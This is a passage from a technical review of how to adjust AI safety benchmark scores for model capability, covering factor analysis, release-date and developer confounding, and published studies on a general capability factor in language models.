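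The second component matters most for safety tests of agents. Wang and colleagues point out that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Among models that attempt harmful tasks equally often, the more skillful ones therefore get worse safety scores.

Let $g$ be general capability, $q$ the second component and $u$ the effect of safety work:

$$s = a + b\,g + k\,q + u.$$

Principal components are uncorrelated, so adjusting for $g$ alone leaves all of $kq$ in the residual. If each standard deviation of $q$ lowers the safety score by 4 points, a model two standard deviations above average on $q$ gets a residual 8 points lower than that of a model with average $q$ and the same general capability and safety training. On a test where agentic skill helps a model notice danger, the error would go the other way. Adding a score for agentic capability to the regression can reduce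 the error in both cases.

### Four ability scores instead of one

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model and suggest extending their method to several dimensions. A 2026 extension of the ECI gives each model four ability scores, with the aim of putting people and models on the same scales. Most people score nearly perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can fit both.

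The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = h_b + \frac{1-h_b}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4}\lambda_{bk}\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)}},$$

where $\theta_{mk}$ is the model's ability on axis $k$, $\lambda_{bk}$ is the benchmark's loading on that axis, $d_b$ is its difficulty, and $h_b$ is the score from guessing. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength on one axis can make up for weakness on another.

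The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that define them:

- Fluid Intelligence covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI.
- Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning covers GPQA, FrontierMath and similar tests.
- Agentic Capabilities covers long tasks, including those in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index.
- Legacy QA covers older question-answering tests that models have largely mastered.

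This version predicted left-out scores far better than a one-dimensional index fitted to the same data. But the data cover only 6% of the possible combinations, and the average test-taker has only about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting procedure found different axes. The researchers had to assume that some groups of people rank above others, such as experts above generalists, and that each release in a model family is expected to improve on the last. With these assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the axes, though four runs placed 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis.

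The assumption about releases is a problem for safety adjustment because it makes the ability scores of models with little data depend partly on release date. The problem is worst for Legacy QA, since no frontier model has taken the tests that define that axis most clearly. An analyst studying current agents would probably do better to combine a general index with the agentic score than to use all four.

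### How much of general capability follows release date

Louis Yiven Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* examines both release date and the value of extra factors. Zhu tested whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything that general benchmarks don't. He took a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026 and kept 421 model configurations (each a single model at one reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

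Zhu set four hypotheses and their numerical thresholds before capturing the data, and reports results that missed the thresholds as failures. This makes it less likely that Zhu chose the analysis to suit the outcome.

In a three-factor model, the leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Release date explained about half the variance in models' scores on this factor ($R^2 = 0.505$). To remove the effect of date, Zhu regressed each benchmark on release date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals.

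The partial correlation formula shows what this does to a pair of benchmarks. Suppose they correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.7 with release date. After the adjustment, their correlation is

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.7 \times 0.7}{1 - 0.7^2} = \frac{0.31}{0.51} \approx 0.61.$$

The benchmarks still go together among models released at the same time, but less closely.

In Zhu's data, the adjustment lowered the leading factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points, just under the threshold of 15. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, which left 89, the drop was 24.1 points. Date probably explains some of the leading factor's dominance, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

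Zhu also had compute figures for 58 of the configurations. Adjusting these for date alone lowered the leading factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by 9.3. Zhu concludes that compute adds little once date is accounted for, but the figures don't quite establish this. Two covariates together always explain at least as much of the variation in each benchmark as one of them does, so the drop was presumably smaller because compute also reduced the other factors. The leading factor's share can then stay high even if the adjustment removed a lot of capability.

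### Several factors against a plain average

Zhu also tested whether several factors predict a benchmark better than one average does. Zhu hid one economic benchmark, summarized the other eleven benchmarks, and used the summary to predict scores on the hidden one for models not used in fitting. The table gives the average result for the four economic benchmarks, with the best prediction method for each row.

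| Information used | Variance predicted ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 0.459 |
| First rotated factor only | 0.110 |
| Plain average of the other benchmarks | 0.771 |
| Three factors | 0.808 |
| Three factors plus details of the model | 0.800 |

Three factors did slightly better than the average. Under ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large slopes, their mean squared error was lower by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The gain was similar for the eight other benchmarks, so it isn't limited to economic tasks.

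The result reversed with random forests and gradient boosting, which predict by repeatedly splitting the models into groups. The average had the smaller error, by 0.23 and 0.18 respectively. Both methods also predicted worse than ridge regression from the average alone, and 96 configurations is a small sample for such flexible methods. The linear result is more relevant to safety adjustment, which normally uses linear regression. The case for three factors still isn't overwhelming, because parallel analysis supported only one. Zhu chose three for exploration, though using two, four or five factors also beat the average.

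An increase in $R^2$ from 0.771 to 0.808 is modest. If a safety benchmark draws on a broad mix of skills, controlling for a good average would probably remove most of the capability effect that controlling for three factors could. The three factors are more likely to matter for a benchmark that depends heavily on one skill, as AgentHarm does.

### Why the first rotated factor predicts so badly

The first factor predicts only 11% of the variance, compared with 77% for a plain average, because it is a rotated factor and not the dominant factor that accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Before using the factors for prediction, Zhu rotated them, replacing them with combinations that are easier to interpret. In the date-adjusted data, the rotated factors correspond roughly to agentic work, academic knowledge and difficult physics. General capability no longer has its own factor and appears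 instead as correlations between the three.

The way Zhu computed the scores then removed most of general capability from each one. Zhu's appendix gives the relationship between the usual factor scores and those in the prediction test:

$$\hat{f}_{\text{usual}} = \Phi\,\hat{f}_{\text{test}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{f}_{\text{test}} = \Phi^{-1}\hat{f}_{\text{usual}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the table of correlations between factors. With two factors that correlate at 0.7,

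$$\Phi^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.51}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.7 \\ -0.7 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first test score is therefore proportional to $f_1 - 0.7f_2$. That is agentic skill minus the part predictable from academic knowledge, or in other words a residual. If overall capability is $f_1 + f_2$, the squared correlation between the two is

$$\frac{(1 + 0.7 - 0.7 \times 1.7)^2}{0.51 \times 3.4} = \frac{0.51^2}{0.51 \times 3.4} = 0.15.$$

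This is close to the 0.110 that Zhu found, though Zhu had three factors and didn't give this explanation. An average adds the skills together, so it keeps what they share. Using all three scores also works, because a regression can recombine them.

An analyst who uses the first rotated factor from a statistics program as the capability covariate could therefore leave most of general capability in the residuals. Using the unrotated first factor, a plain average, or all the rotated factors together would avoid this.

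### Release date as a covariate

Release date is the easiest covariate to obtain, because developers announce it for both closed and open models and it requires no testing. Leaked benchmark questions don't affect it, and it reflects improvements in data, algorithms and post-training that training compute doesn't measure.

Release date is a poor substitute for a capability score. Developers often release a small, cheap model on the same day as their strongest one, and an adjustment for date treats the two as equally capable. In Zhu's test, release timing and scale together predicted 46% of the variance in economic scores, far less than the benchmark average did.

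A more serious problem is that adjusting for release date also removes the effect of better safety methods, which improve over time too. Suppose that safety scores rise by 6 points a year because models become more capable, and by another 4 because developers get better at safety training. Adjusting for date removes all 10 points. A developer that kept pace with the industry would have a residual near zero every year, even if its models were becoming much safer.

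Adjusting for capability without date can also go wrong. If capability and safety training both improve each year, the regression attributes some of the gain from safety training to capability, and the slope is too steep. Including both variables can separate them, provided that models released at the same time differ in capability:

$$s_m = a + b\,c_m + d\,t_m + u_m.$$

Here $t_m$ is the release date of model $m$. The residual $u_m$ compares a model with others of the same capability and age, which suits a buyer choosing among current models. To study progress over time, an analyst can fit the same equation but subtract only the capability part:

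$$s_m - a - b\,c_m = d\,t_m + u_m.$$

This keeps the 4 points a year in the adjusted score. But besides progress in safety, the date slope $d$ includes any other change over time, such as safety questions leaking into training text or capability gains that the covariate doesn't measure.

### Comparing only within a developer

Developers differ in many ways that no benchmark records, including their data, their engineering and how much safety training they do. A fixed effect deals with these differences by giving each developer its own constant. For model $i$ from developer $j$,

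$$s_{ij} = a_j + b\,c_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

Subtracting the developer's averages removes the constant:

$$s_{ij} - \bar{s}_j = b\,(c_{ij} - \bar{c}_j) + (e_{ij} - \bar{e}_j).$$

The slope now depends only on comparisons between models from the same developer. An invented example with two developers shows how much this can matter.

| Developer | Capability | Safety | Residual from one line for all models |
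|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 80 | −2.6 |
| X | 50 | 82 | +5.2 |
| Y | 70 | 60 | −5.2 |
| Y | 80 | 62 | +2.6 |

A single line fitted to all four models has a slope of −0.58, so safety seems to fall as capability rises. Within each developer, however, the more capable model is safer, and the slope is +0.2. Adjusting with the single line removes nearly the whole gap between the developers as if it were due to capability, leaving X's average residual only 2.6 points higher than Y's. With developer fixed effects, the constants are 72 for X and 46 for Y, so X is 26 points safer at equal capability.

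The fixed-effects result is more believable if the developers train for safety differently. But it depends on the slope of 0.2 also holding between capability scores of 50 and 70, where neither developer has a model.

All four residuals are zero in the fixed-effects regression because each developer's constant accounts for its safety advantage. Analysts should therefore compare developers by their constants, and use the residuals only to compare models from the same developer. Wang and colleagues found that correlations between capability and safety within developers varied in sign and averaged near zero.

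Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied fixed effects to capability itself. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and fitted

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c\log_{10} C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the score, $C_i$ is training compute, $\delta_t$ is the effect of the release period and $\nu_j$ is the effect of the developer. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. Developer effects explained between 14% and 34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress over time explained 3% to 10%.

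Microsoft's developer effect was 1.41 higher than that of small developers. With the estimated compute slope of 0.79, this equals the effect of about $10^{1.41/0.79} \approx 60$ times as much compute, and would raise a model's score from 30% to 64%. In a regression of safety scores on compute, a developer fixed effect would remove this advantage from Microsoft's residuals, along with any difference in safety training. Adding a capability score is usually better because it can account for the advantage without removing the effect of safety training.

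Controlling for developer still leaves large differences between models from the same company. After controlling for compute, developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th.

Fixed effects can also apply to a model family instead of a whole company. *Sloth* (2024) models a few underlying skills and gives each family its own efficiency at turning compute into skill. One model per family is enough to estimate that efficiency. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also combines several abilities with family effects, and reports that patterns specific to skills and families describe hundreds of models better than one general law does. Both papers aim to predict capability, but they support the idea that an analyst may need several skills and family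 effects together.

### Comparing within a model and a language

If the same models take a test in several languages, an analyst can use fixed effects for both model and language. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten frontier models and ten languages. It measured how often jailbreak prompts written for a particular country succeeded, and gave every model the same 500 questions from a multilingual version of MMLU in each language.

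Across the 100 combinations of model and language, MMLU accuracy and attack success had a correlation of −0.47. Models seemed to resist attacks better where their general ability was higher. The researchers then removed the model and language averages from both measures. For a score $x_{ml}$ of model $m$ in language $l$, this means computing

$$\tilde{x}_{ml} = x_{ml} - \bar{x}_m - \bar{x}_l + \bar{x}.$$

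The correlation fell to −0.03. The adjustment also weakened the correlation between MMLU and cultural sensitivity from +0.84 to +0.23. Cultural sensitivity is how often a model notices a local taboo hidden in an ordinary request.

Most of the original correlation with attack success therefore came from overall differences between models or between languages. Average attack success ranged from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. It also differed between languages with similar MMLU averages, such as Arabic (84.7% on MMLU, 57.0% attack success) and Turkish (84.5% on MMLU, 39.1% attack success). Each language represents one country and has its own set of prompts, so the data can't separate the effect of the language from that of the prompts.

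General ability could still affect resistance to attacks despite the correlation of −0.03. The MMLU averages for the ten languages span only 84.4% to 89.2%, which leaves little variation to learn from. An 86% score on 500 questions also has a standard error of about 1.6 points, although using the same questions in every language cancels some of that error. Even if the 100 combinations were otherwise independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from roughly −0.25 to +0.19.

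The adjusted correlation also measures only whether a model is safer in the languages where it does unusually well. It can't show whether more capable models are safer overall, because the adjustment removes the differences between model averages.

### What each added variable costs

Safety studies often have only twenty to forty models, and every added covariate uses up a degree of freedom. In a regression on $n$ models, $p$ useless covariates explain on average $p/(n-1)$ of the variance by chance. Ten would explain 53% of the variance in safety scores among 20 models, and 26% among 40. This would shrink the residuals and remove real differences in safety from them.

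The result can be unstable, as with the five invented models from the start. Adjusting for the benchmark score alone gave D the best residual, +3. With log compute as a second covariate, estimated safety falls by 3.1 points for each tenfold increase in compute at a given benchmark score. The residuals for A to E become −0.6, +1.6, −1.1, −0.1 and +0.3, so D drops to third and B takes the lead. The regression estimates three coefficients from only five models, and the ranking changes mainly because D, with its unusually low compute, determines the compute slope.

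Correlated covariates make the slopes less certain. If release date explains half the variance of the capability score, adding it doubles the sampling variance of the capability slope if the residual noise stays the same, which makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. Adding date can reduce that noise if date predicts safety well, but in a small sample the adjustment may still be less reliable.

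Fixed effects need especially large samples. Wang and colleagues' main panel has 22 models from nine developers, and Anthropic, Google and Cohere have only one each. When a developer has only one model, its constant fits that model exactly, so the model contributes nothing to the slope. The other 19 models would have to be used to estimate six constants and the slope. Even with 809 models, Mertens and colleagues put the smaller developers into three groups, and they used three broad release periods because some quarters had too few models.

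With 20 models, a sensible limit is one general capability score plus one extra covariate. The best extra covariate depends on the safety test and the models being compared. For example, agentic skill suits AgentHarm, and release date suits a comparison of models released several years apart. An analyst should choose the covariate before seeing the residuals, since trying several and keeping one makes it easy to find an adjustment that favors a particular model.

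## How much one factor explains, and whether it is ability or scale

Adjusting safety scores for one general capability score makes sense if models differ mainly along one dimension. Since 2023, researchers have examined this by scoring many models on many capability benchmarks and calculating how much of the variation the first principal component, or the leading common factor, explains. Most of their figures fall between 65% and 80%. This range is weak evidence that the studies agree, because they calculated different quantities and because benchmarks that correlate well always produce a large share. A large share also doesn't show whether the factor is a general ability, a stand-in for model size, or a sign that developers improve many separate skills at the same time.

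### Published shares

In the earliest of these studies, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on HELM, a large collection of language tasks, and found three factors, which they labelled language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 open models and found a factor with high loadings on every test, which they named "artificial general ability". *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) tested 83 models on eight Danish-language tasks. The table adds results from six other studies. Rows marked "historical" date from before 2025 and describe models that developers have since replaced.

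| Study | Date | Models | Tests | Method | Largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 2023, historical | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, three factors | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 2024, historical | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis, two factors | 65.6% of total variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 2024, historical | 77 base | 8 | Principal components | Nearly 80% of total variance |
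| Ren and colleagues | 2024, historical | 26 chat | 12 | Principal components | 70.8% of total variance |
| Ren and colleagues | 2024, historical | 27 base | 12 | Principal components | 78.3% of total variance |
| Holm and colleagues | 2024, historical | 83 | 8 | Principal components | 75% of total variance |
| Kearns | 2025 | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis, five factors | 72% of shared variance |
| Epoch AI | Late 2025 or later | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | Principal components, gaps filled in | About half of total variance |
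| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 2026 | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis, one factor | 75% of total variance |
| *One Capability or Many?* | 2026 | 96 | 12 | Principal components | 79.4% of total variance |

One factor still dominates among recent models. The two 2026 studies used much harder tests, some of them agentic, and found that one factor explains about as much of the variation in scores as it did in 2024. Epoch AI's figure is clearly lower.

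### Total variance and shared variance

Some researchers report a factor's share of all the variance in the benchmark scores, and others report its share of only the variance that their factors explain together. Holm and colleagues did both with the same data. Their first principal component explains 75% of the variance, but their leading factor accounts for 93%. The second factor accounts for the remaining 7%, so the 93% is evidently a share of the variance that the two factors explain, which excludes variance specific to each test.

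Zhu gives enough detail to calculate three different shares of variance for the same 96 model configurations. The twelve benchmarks are standardized, so the total variance is 12. The first principal component has a variance of 9.53, and the three factors explain 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, for a total of 10.45.

- The component's share of total variance is 9.53/12 = 79.4%.
- The leading factor's share of shared variance is 7.79/10.45 = 74.5%.
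- The leading factor's share of total variance is 7.79/12 = 64.9%.

All three are correct. The component has the largest share because it also absorbs some variance specific to individual tests.

A factor's share of the shared variance depends on how many factors the researcher extracts. If only one is extracted, it always accounts for 100%, so Zhu used three for this calculation. The share also depends on rotation. Burnell and colleagues let their three factors correlate, and the largest correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two. Those correlations contain part of general capability, so the 33% in the table greatly understates how much the tests have in common.

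The share of total variance is more useful for adjusting safety scores, because it shows how much of the variance in a typical benchmark the covariate could explain. In a one-factor model, it is the average squared loading. The loadings in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* range from 0.943 for GPQA Diamond to 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The factor therefore explains 89% of the variance in GPQA Diamond, 59% in Humanity's Last Exam, and 75% on average across all ten benchmarks.

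### The smallest share a first component can have

The average correlation between benchmarks sets a lower limit on the first component's share. Suppose there are $b$ standardized benchmarks, and let $r_{jk}$ be the correlation between benchmarks $j$ and $k$. A weighted sum with weights $w_j$ has the variance

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{k} w_j\,w_k\,r_{jk}.$$

The first component has the weights that make this as large as possible while their squares add up to 1. Equal weights of $1/\sqrt{b}$ also meet that condition, so the component's variance must be at least as large as theirs. With equal weights, the double sum is $1/b$ times the sum of all the entries in the correlation table. There are $b$ ones on the diagonal and $b(b-1)$ other entries, whose average is $r$. The variance is therefore

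$$\frac{b + b(b-1)\,r}{b} = 1 + (b-1)\,r.$$

Dividing by the total variance, $b$, gives the lower bound:

$$\text{share of first component} \;\ge\; \frac{1+(b-1)\,r}{b}.$$

Ren and colleagues had twelve benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.675 among chat models. With that average, the first principal component must explain at least (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12 = 70.2% of the variance, and they reported 70.8%. Choosing the best weights gained only 0.6 percentage points over equal weights. Anyone who knew the average correlation could have predicted the 70.8% almost exactly, so the two numbers are not separate evidence for a general factor.

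The next table gives the bound for several combinations.

| Average correlation | 2 tests | 8 tests | 12 tests | 40 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 39% | 36% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 56% | 54% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 74% | 73% | 71% |

The bound falls toward the average correlation as the number of tests grows. A study with eight benchmarks will therefore tend to report a somewhat larger share than one with forty, even if the tests in both are equally correlated.

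Burnell and colleagues used 27 tasks, which according to Kearns had an average correlation of 0.56. By the same bound, the first principal component must explain at least 58% of the total variance. Their data therefore contain a strong general component, even though they reported three factors, none of which explained more than a third of the shared variance.

### Ranks, missing scores and the range of models

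The first component explains 79.4% of the variance in scores on Zhu's benchmarks, below the 80.8% minimum that the rule gives for their average correlation of 0.79. The rule doesn't apply here because it requires the average correlation and the component to come from the same kind of correlation. The 0.79 is a Spearman correlation, calculated from ranks, while the component comes from raw scores.

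The choice between ranks and raw scores can matter much more than this. When Zhu repeated the factor analysis with ranks, the leading factor's share of shared variance rose from 74.5% to 94.5%. Converting accuracies to log-odds raised it to 91.8%. On several of the benchmarks, most models score near zero and a few score much higher, so raw correlations depend heavily on those few. Keeping one configuration per model, instead of several reasoning settings, raised the share to 90.2%. These choices change the share by more than most rows of the first table differ from each other.

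The range of models has a similar effect. Suppose each benchmark score is capability plus an independent error with variance 1. If capability has a variance of 4 across models, any two benchmarks correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and with twelve benchmarks the first component explains at least 82% of the variance. If an analyst keeps only models of similar strength, which halves the standard deviation of capability, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the minimum share to 54%, even though the benchmarks and the remaining models have not changed.

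Epoch AI points to this effect in its analysis of correlations between benchmarks. METR's time horizon covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

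Epoch AI compared about fifteen benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. One would expect a much larger gap if the tests mainly measured separate skills. But some pairs had only five models in common, so many individual correlations are very uncertain.

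An average correlation of 0.73 among fifteen benchmarks implies that the first principal component explains at least 75% of the variance, but in Epoch AI's analysis the first component explained only about half. Epoch AI used different benchmarks, all from 2023 or later, including tests of video, computer use and games. It also used log-odds and filled in missing scores from similar models, but filling in scores this way is more likely to raise the share than to lower it. The newer and more varied benchmarks are therefore a more plausible reason for the low figure, though nobody has separated these effects.

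Researchers handle missing scores differently. Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of theirs, so their result hardly depends on how they filled them in. Zhu filled in none and used only the 96 configurations with complete scores. Someone considered these configurations worth testing on expensive agentic benchmarks, so they may vary less in capability than the full set.

An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that a published share applies to the models in a particular safety study. Recalculating the share for those models takes little work and shows whether one capability score summarizes them reasonably well.

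### Whether the factor is model size

Kearns makes the strongest case that the general factor mostly reflects scale. The study covers 4,395 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that ran its own tests. The models range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, and each had scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, such as evaluating logical expressions, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects that people swap.

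In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, the first explained 72% of the shared variance, and 15 of the 19 subtasks loaded most heavily on it. Parameter count explained 47% of the variance in models' scores on this factor ($R^2 = 0.474$), although model size was not an input to the analysis. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best understood as a proxy for scale, and that Ilić and Gignac's "artificial general ability" probably is too.

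Kearns then removed the effect of model size from each subtask by fitting a curve that predicts the score from log parameter count. Size explained 52% of the variance in a subtask about humorous changes to names, but only 12% in a logic puzzle about who is lying. After the adjustment, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

The partial correlation formula shows how large that effect is. As a simplification, suppose that every pair of subtasks correlates at 0.64 and that size explains the same share $q$ of the variance in each subtask. Then

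$$\frac{0.64 - q}{1 - q} = 0.48, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{0.16}{0.52} \approx 0.31.$$

Size accounts for 0.31 of the original correlation of 0.64, or about half. This is close to the 47% Kearns found for the factor itself. If the subtasks had nothing in common except size, $q$ would be 0.64 and the adjusted correlation would be zero.

Only about half of what these subtasks have in common correlates with parameter count, so calling the factor a proxy for size is too strong. But parameter count is a poor measure of scale across developers, so training compute might explain more of the factor.

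A factor that measures real ability would also correlate with size, because larger models learn more from their training. Similarly, height correlates strongly with age among children, but a tape measure still measures height. The factor would be a problem for safety adjustment if it reflected only size and missed differences between equally large models, but Kearns's data don't support that.

All 19 subtasks are multiple-choice, so skill with that format may also contribute to the factor. The leaderboard closed in March 2025 because its tests did not cover newer reasoning and agentic abilities.

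### A model with size built in

Kearns proposes an alternative called the structured capabilities model, which treats size as an influence on several capabilities. For capability $k$ of model $m$ with $n_m$ parameters,

$$f_{km} = w_k \log n_m + \varepsilon_{km},$$

where $w_k$ is the effect of size and $\varepsilon_{km}$ is the part that size doesn't predict. The score on subtask $j$, after a transformation, is then

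$$B'_{jm} = \sum_{k} L_{jk}\, f_{km} + e_{jm},$$

where $L_{jk}$ is a loading and $e_{jm}$ is an error specific to that subtask.

The transformation corrects for guessing. If guessing gives a score of $c$, then a benchmark score of $B$ becomes $\ln\frac{B-c}{1-B}$, apart from constants. On a test with two options, where $c = 0.5$, a model with 75% accuracy gets $\ln(0.25/0.25) = 0$, and one with 90% gets $\ln(0.4/0.1) \approx 1.39$. A model that scores no better than guessing has no finite transformed score.

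In the structured model, the three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so no single factor dominates. Kearns takes this as evidence that the dominant factor was illusory and disappears once the model includes size. But in Kearns's version with the transformed scores and no size term, the three shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The split therefore seems to come from transforming the scores, not from accounting for size. Zhu at first attributed the fall from 72% to 41% to a size correction, but later corrected the mistake.

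The split is also consistent with a general capability factor. Kearns's three factors can correlate with one another, and all of them rise with model size, so a general factor may still be present in the correlations between them.

AIC and BIC, two statistical criteria that penalize extra parameters, were better with size included, while the other measures of fit were slightly better without it. Size clearly helps predict the scores, but neither result is enough to determine whether the factor is an ability.

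Kearns also compared how well the two approaches predict scores on a subtask left out of the analysis. For each of the 19 subtasks, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted a line using the 80% of models with the lowest scores, and predicted the scores of the top 20%.

| Information used for the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Factors from the structured model | 1.156 |
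| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Parameter count only | 3.561 |

The structured model had a lower error than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One subtask, about working out when events could have happened, accounts for 70% of the total gain. Without it, the average error would be 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components. A paired test suits this design better because both methods predict the same subtasks, but its result isn't significant either (t is about 1.4). These results are not firm evidence that analysts should replace principal components with the structured model.

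The bottom row is more informative because it shows that predictions from parameter count alone had two to three times the error of predictions from other benchmarks. If the common factors reflected only size, parameter count should have predicted about as well as the other benchmarks did.

### One ability, or many skills that improve together

Even if the factor reflects more than size, it might not be a single ability. Epoch AI describes two readings. On the "deep" reading, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that raises it improves the model at everything. On the "contingent" reading, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, but customers want all of them, so developers with more resources improve them together.

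Both readings can produce the same benchmark correlations. Suppose each test score has an independent part with a variance of 1 and a shared part with a variance of 3. The shared part is general ability on the deep reading, and the developer's overall investment, which goes equally into every skill, on the contingent reading. Either way, any two tests correlate at 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so no factor analysis of those scores can distinguish the two readings, however many models it includes. Zhu makes the same point about the correlations in the 2026 leaderboard data.

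Changing one skill at a time would distinguish the deep reading from the contingent one. If a developer trains a model only on coding, the deep reading predicts that its results in law and biology will also improve, while the contingent reading predicts that they will stay about the same. A clean experiment would compare two copies of one model that differ only in the extra training, using tests whose content doesn't overlap with that training.

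Some evidence for the deep reading comes from model families. Ruan and colleagues found that general capability rises steadily with compute within a family, where the developer trains every size in much the same way. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 is better than the 7-billion one at nearly everything, although nobody worked on each skill separately to make it so. This is hard to explain under the contingent reading. A weaker form of that reading could still be right, because the training text already covers all those skills and a larger model may learn each of them better.

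Developers' spending, however, suggests that the contingent reading is right. They invest heavily in specialized training data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would make less sense if improving one skill improved them all. This evidence isn't conclusive, since training on specialized tasks may also generalize well. Epoch AI also sees its small second component, on which Claude models stand out, as weak evidence for the contingent reading.

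Another test is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure no model trained on it, and see whether its scores follow general capability. Epoch AI mentions two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. And benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which could make exceptions to the general pattern look more common than they are.

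*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* comes close to such a test. It adapts three psychological tests for language models, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a grid of abstract figures. Across ten models, the average of the three tests correlated at 0.86 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks. But the image version of Raven's matrices alone correlated at only 0.09. With ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the low correlation could easily be due to chance. Difficulty processing images could also explain it, since nearly all the benchmarks in the average are text-only and the models generally did worse on images.

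The Danish tests by Holm and colleagues share one dominant factor, but their overall score correlated only at about 0.5 with scores on English leaderboards. The two comparisons covered 12 and 15 models, and both 95% intervals reach zero or below. If the correlation is roughly right, the dominant factor in one set of tests can differ considerably from that in another.

The evidence best fits a mixture of the two explanations. Pretraining a larger model on more text seems to raise many skills at once, while later training is probably more specific. When adjusting safety scores, an analyst can rely on a single capability score only to the extent that the general factor reflects a shared underlying ability. That factor would also shrink if developers began to specialize, even if the benchmarks stayed the same.

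### Why a large share says little about a safety score

The published shares of variance cover only capability tests, so a factor that explains 75% of the variance in those tests may explain nearly all or almost none of the variance in a given safety score.

Adding a safety test to the calculation doesn't solve this. In Ren and colleagues' chat models, the first component explains 70.8% of a total variance of 12, or about 8.5. If a safety benchmark uncorrelated with all twelve capability tests were added, the total variance would rise to 13 and the first component would still explain 8.5, or 65%. That would look like a strong general factor for the whole set, although it would explain none of the safety benchmark's variance.

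The relevant number is the squared correlation between the capability score and the particular safety score. With rank correlations, this is the share of variance in the models' safety ranks that capability predicts. Ren and colleagues report correlations of 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for arena ratings, so capability predicts 62% and 39% of the variance in ranks. At their 40% threshold for a low correlation, it would predict 16%.

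With only 26 models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.7, so capability could explain anywhere from none to almost half of the variance in the safety score.

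## What an imperfect capability measure leaves behind

Every capability measure contains some error. Exam scores change with the prompt, arena ratings rise with a cheerful tone, and an index can give coding too much weight. An analyst who adjusts for such a measure removes only part of the effect of capability. The rest stays in the residuals, where it looks like a difference in safety. Epidemiologists call this residual confounding.

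Adjusting for an imperfect capability measure leaves some confounding behind, which is easy to overlook. According to *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, researchers often report that they controlled for a variable and conclude that it can't have biased their results.

### Two safety scores and a noisy covariate

Suppose that two safety scores, $X$ and $Y$, each correlate at 0.8 with true capability $C$ and have nothing else in common. They then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. Adjusting for true capability would give a partial correlation of

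$$\frac{0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.8}{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.$$

In practice the analyst has only a covariate $Z$ with reliability $\rho$, the share of its variance that reflects capability. Its correlation with true capability is $\sqrt{\rho}$. If the error in $Z$ is random, each safety score correlates with $Z$ at $0.8\sqrt{\rho}$, and the partial correlation becomes

$$r_{XY\cdot Z} = \frac{0.64 - 0.64\rho}{1 - 0.64\rho}.$$

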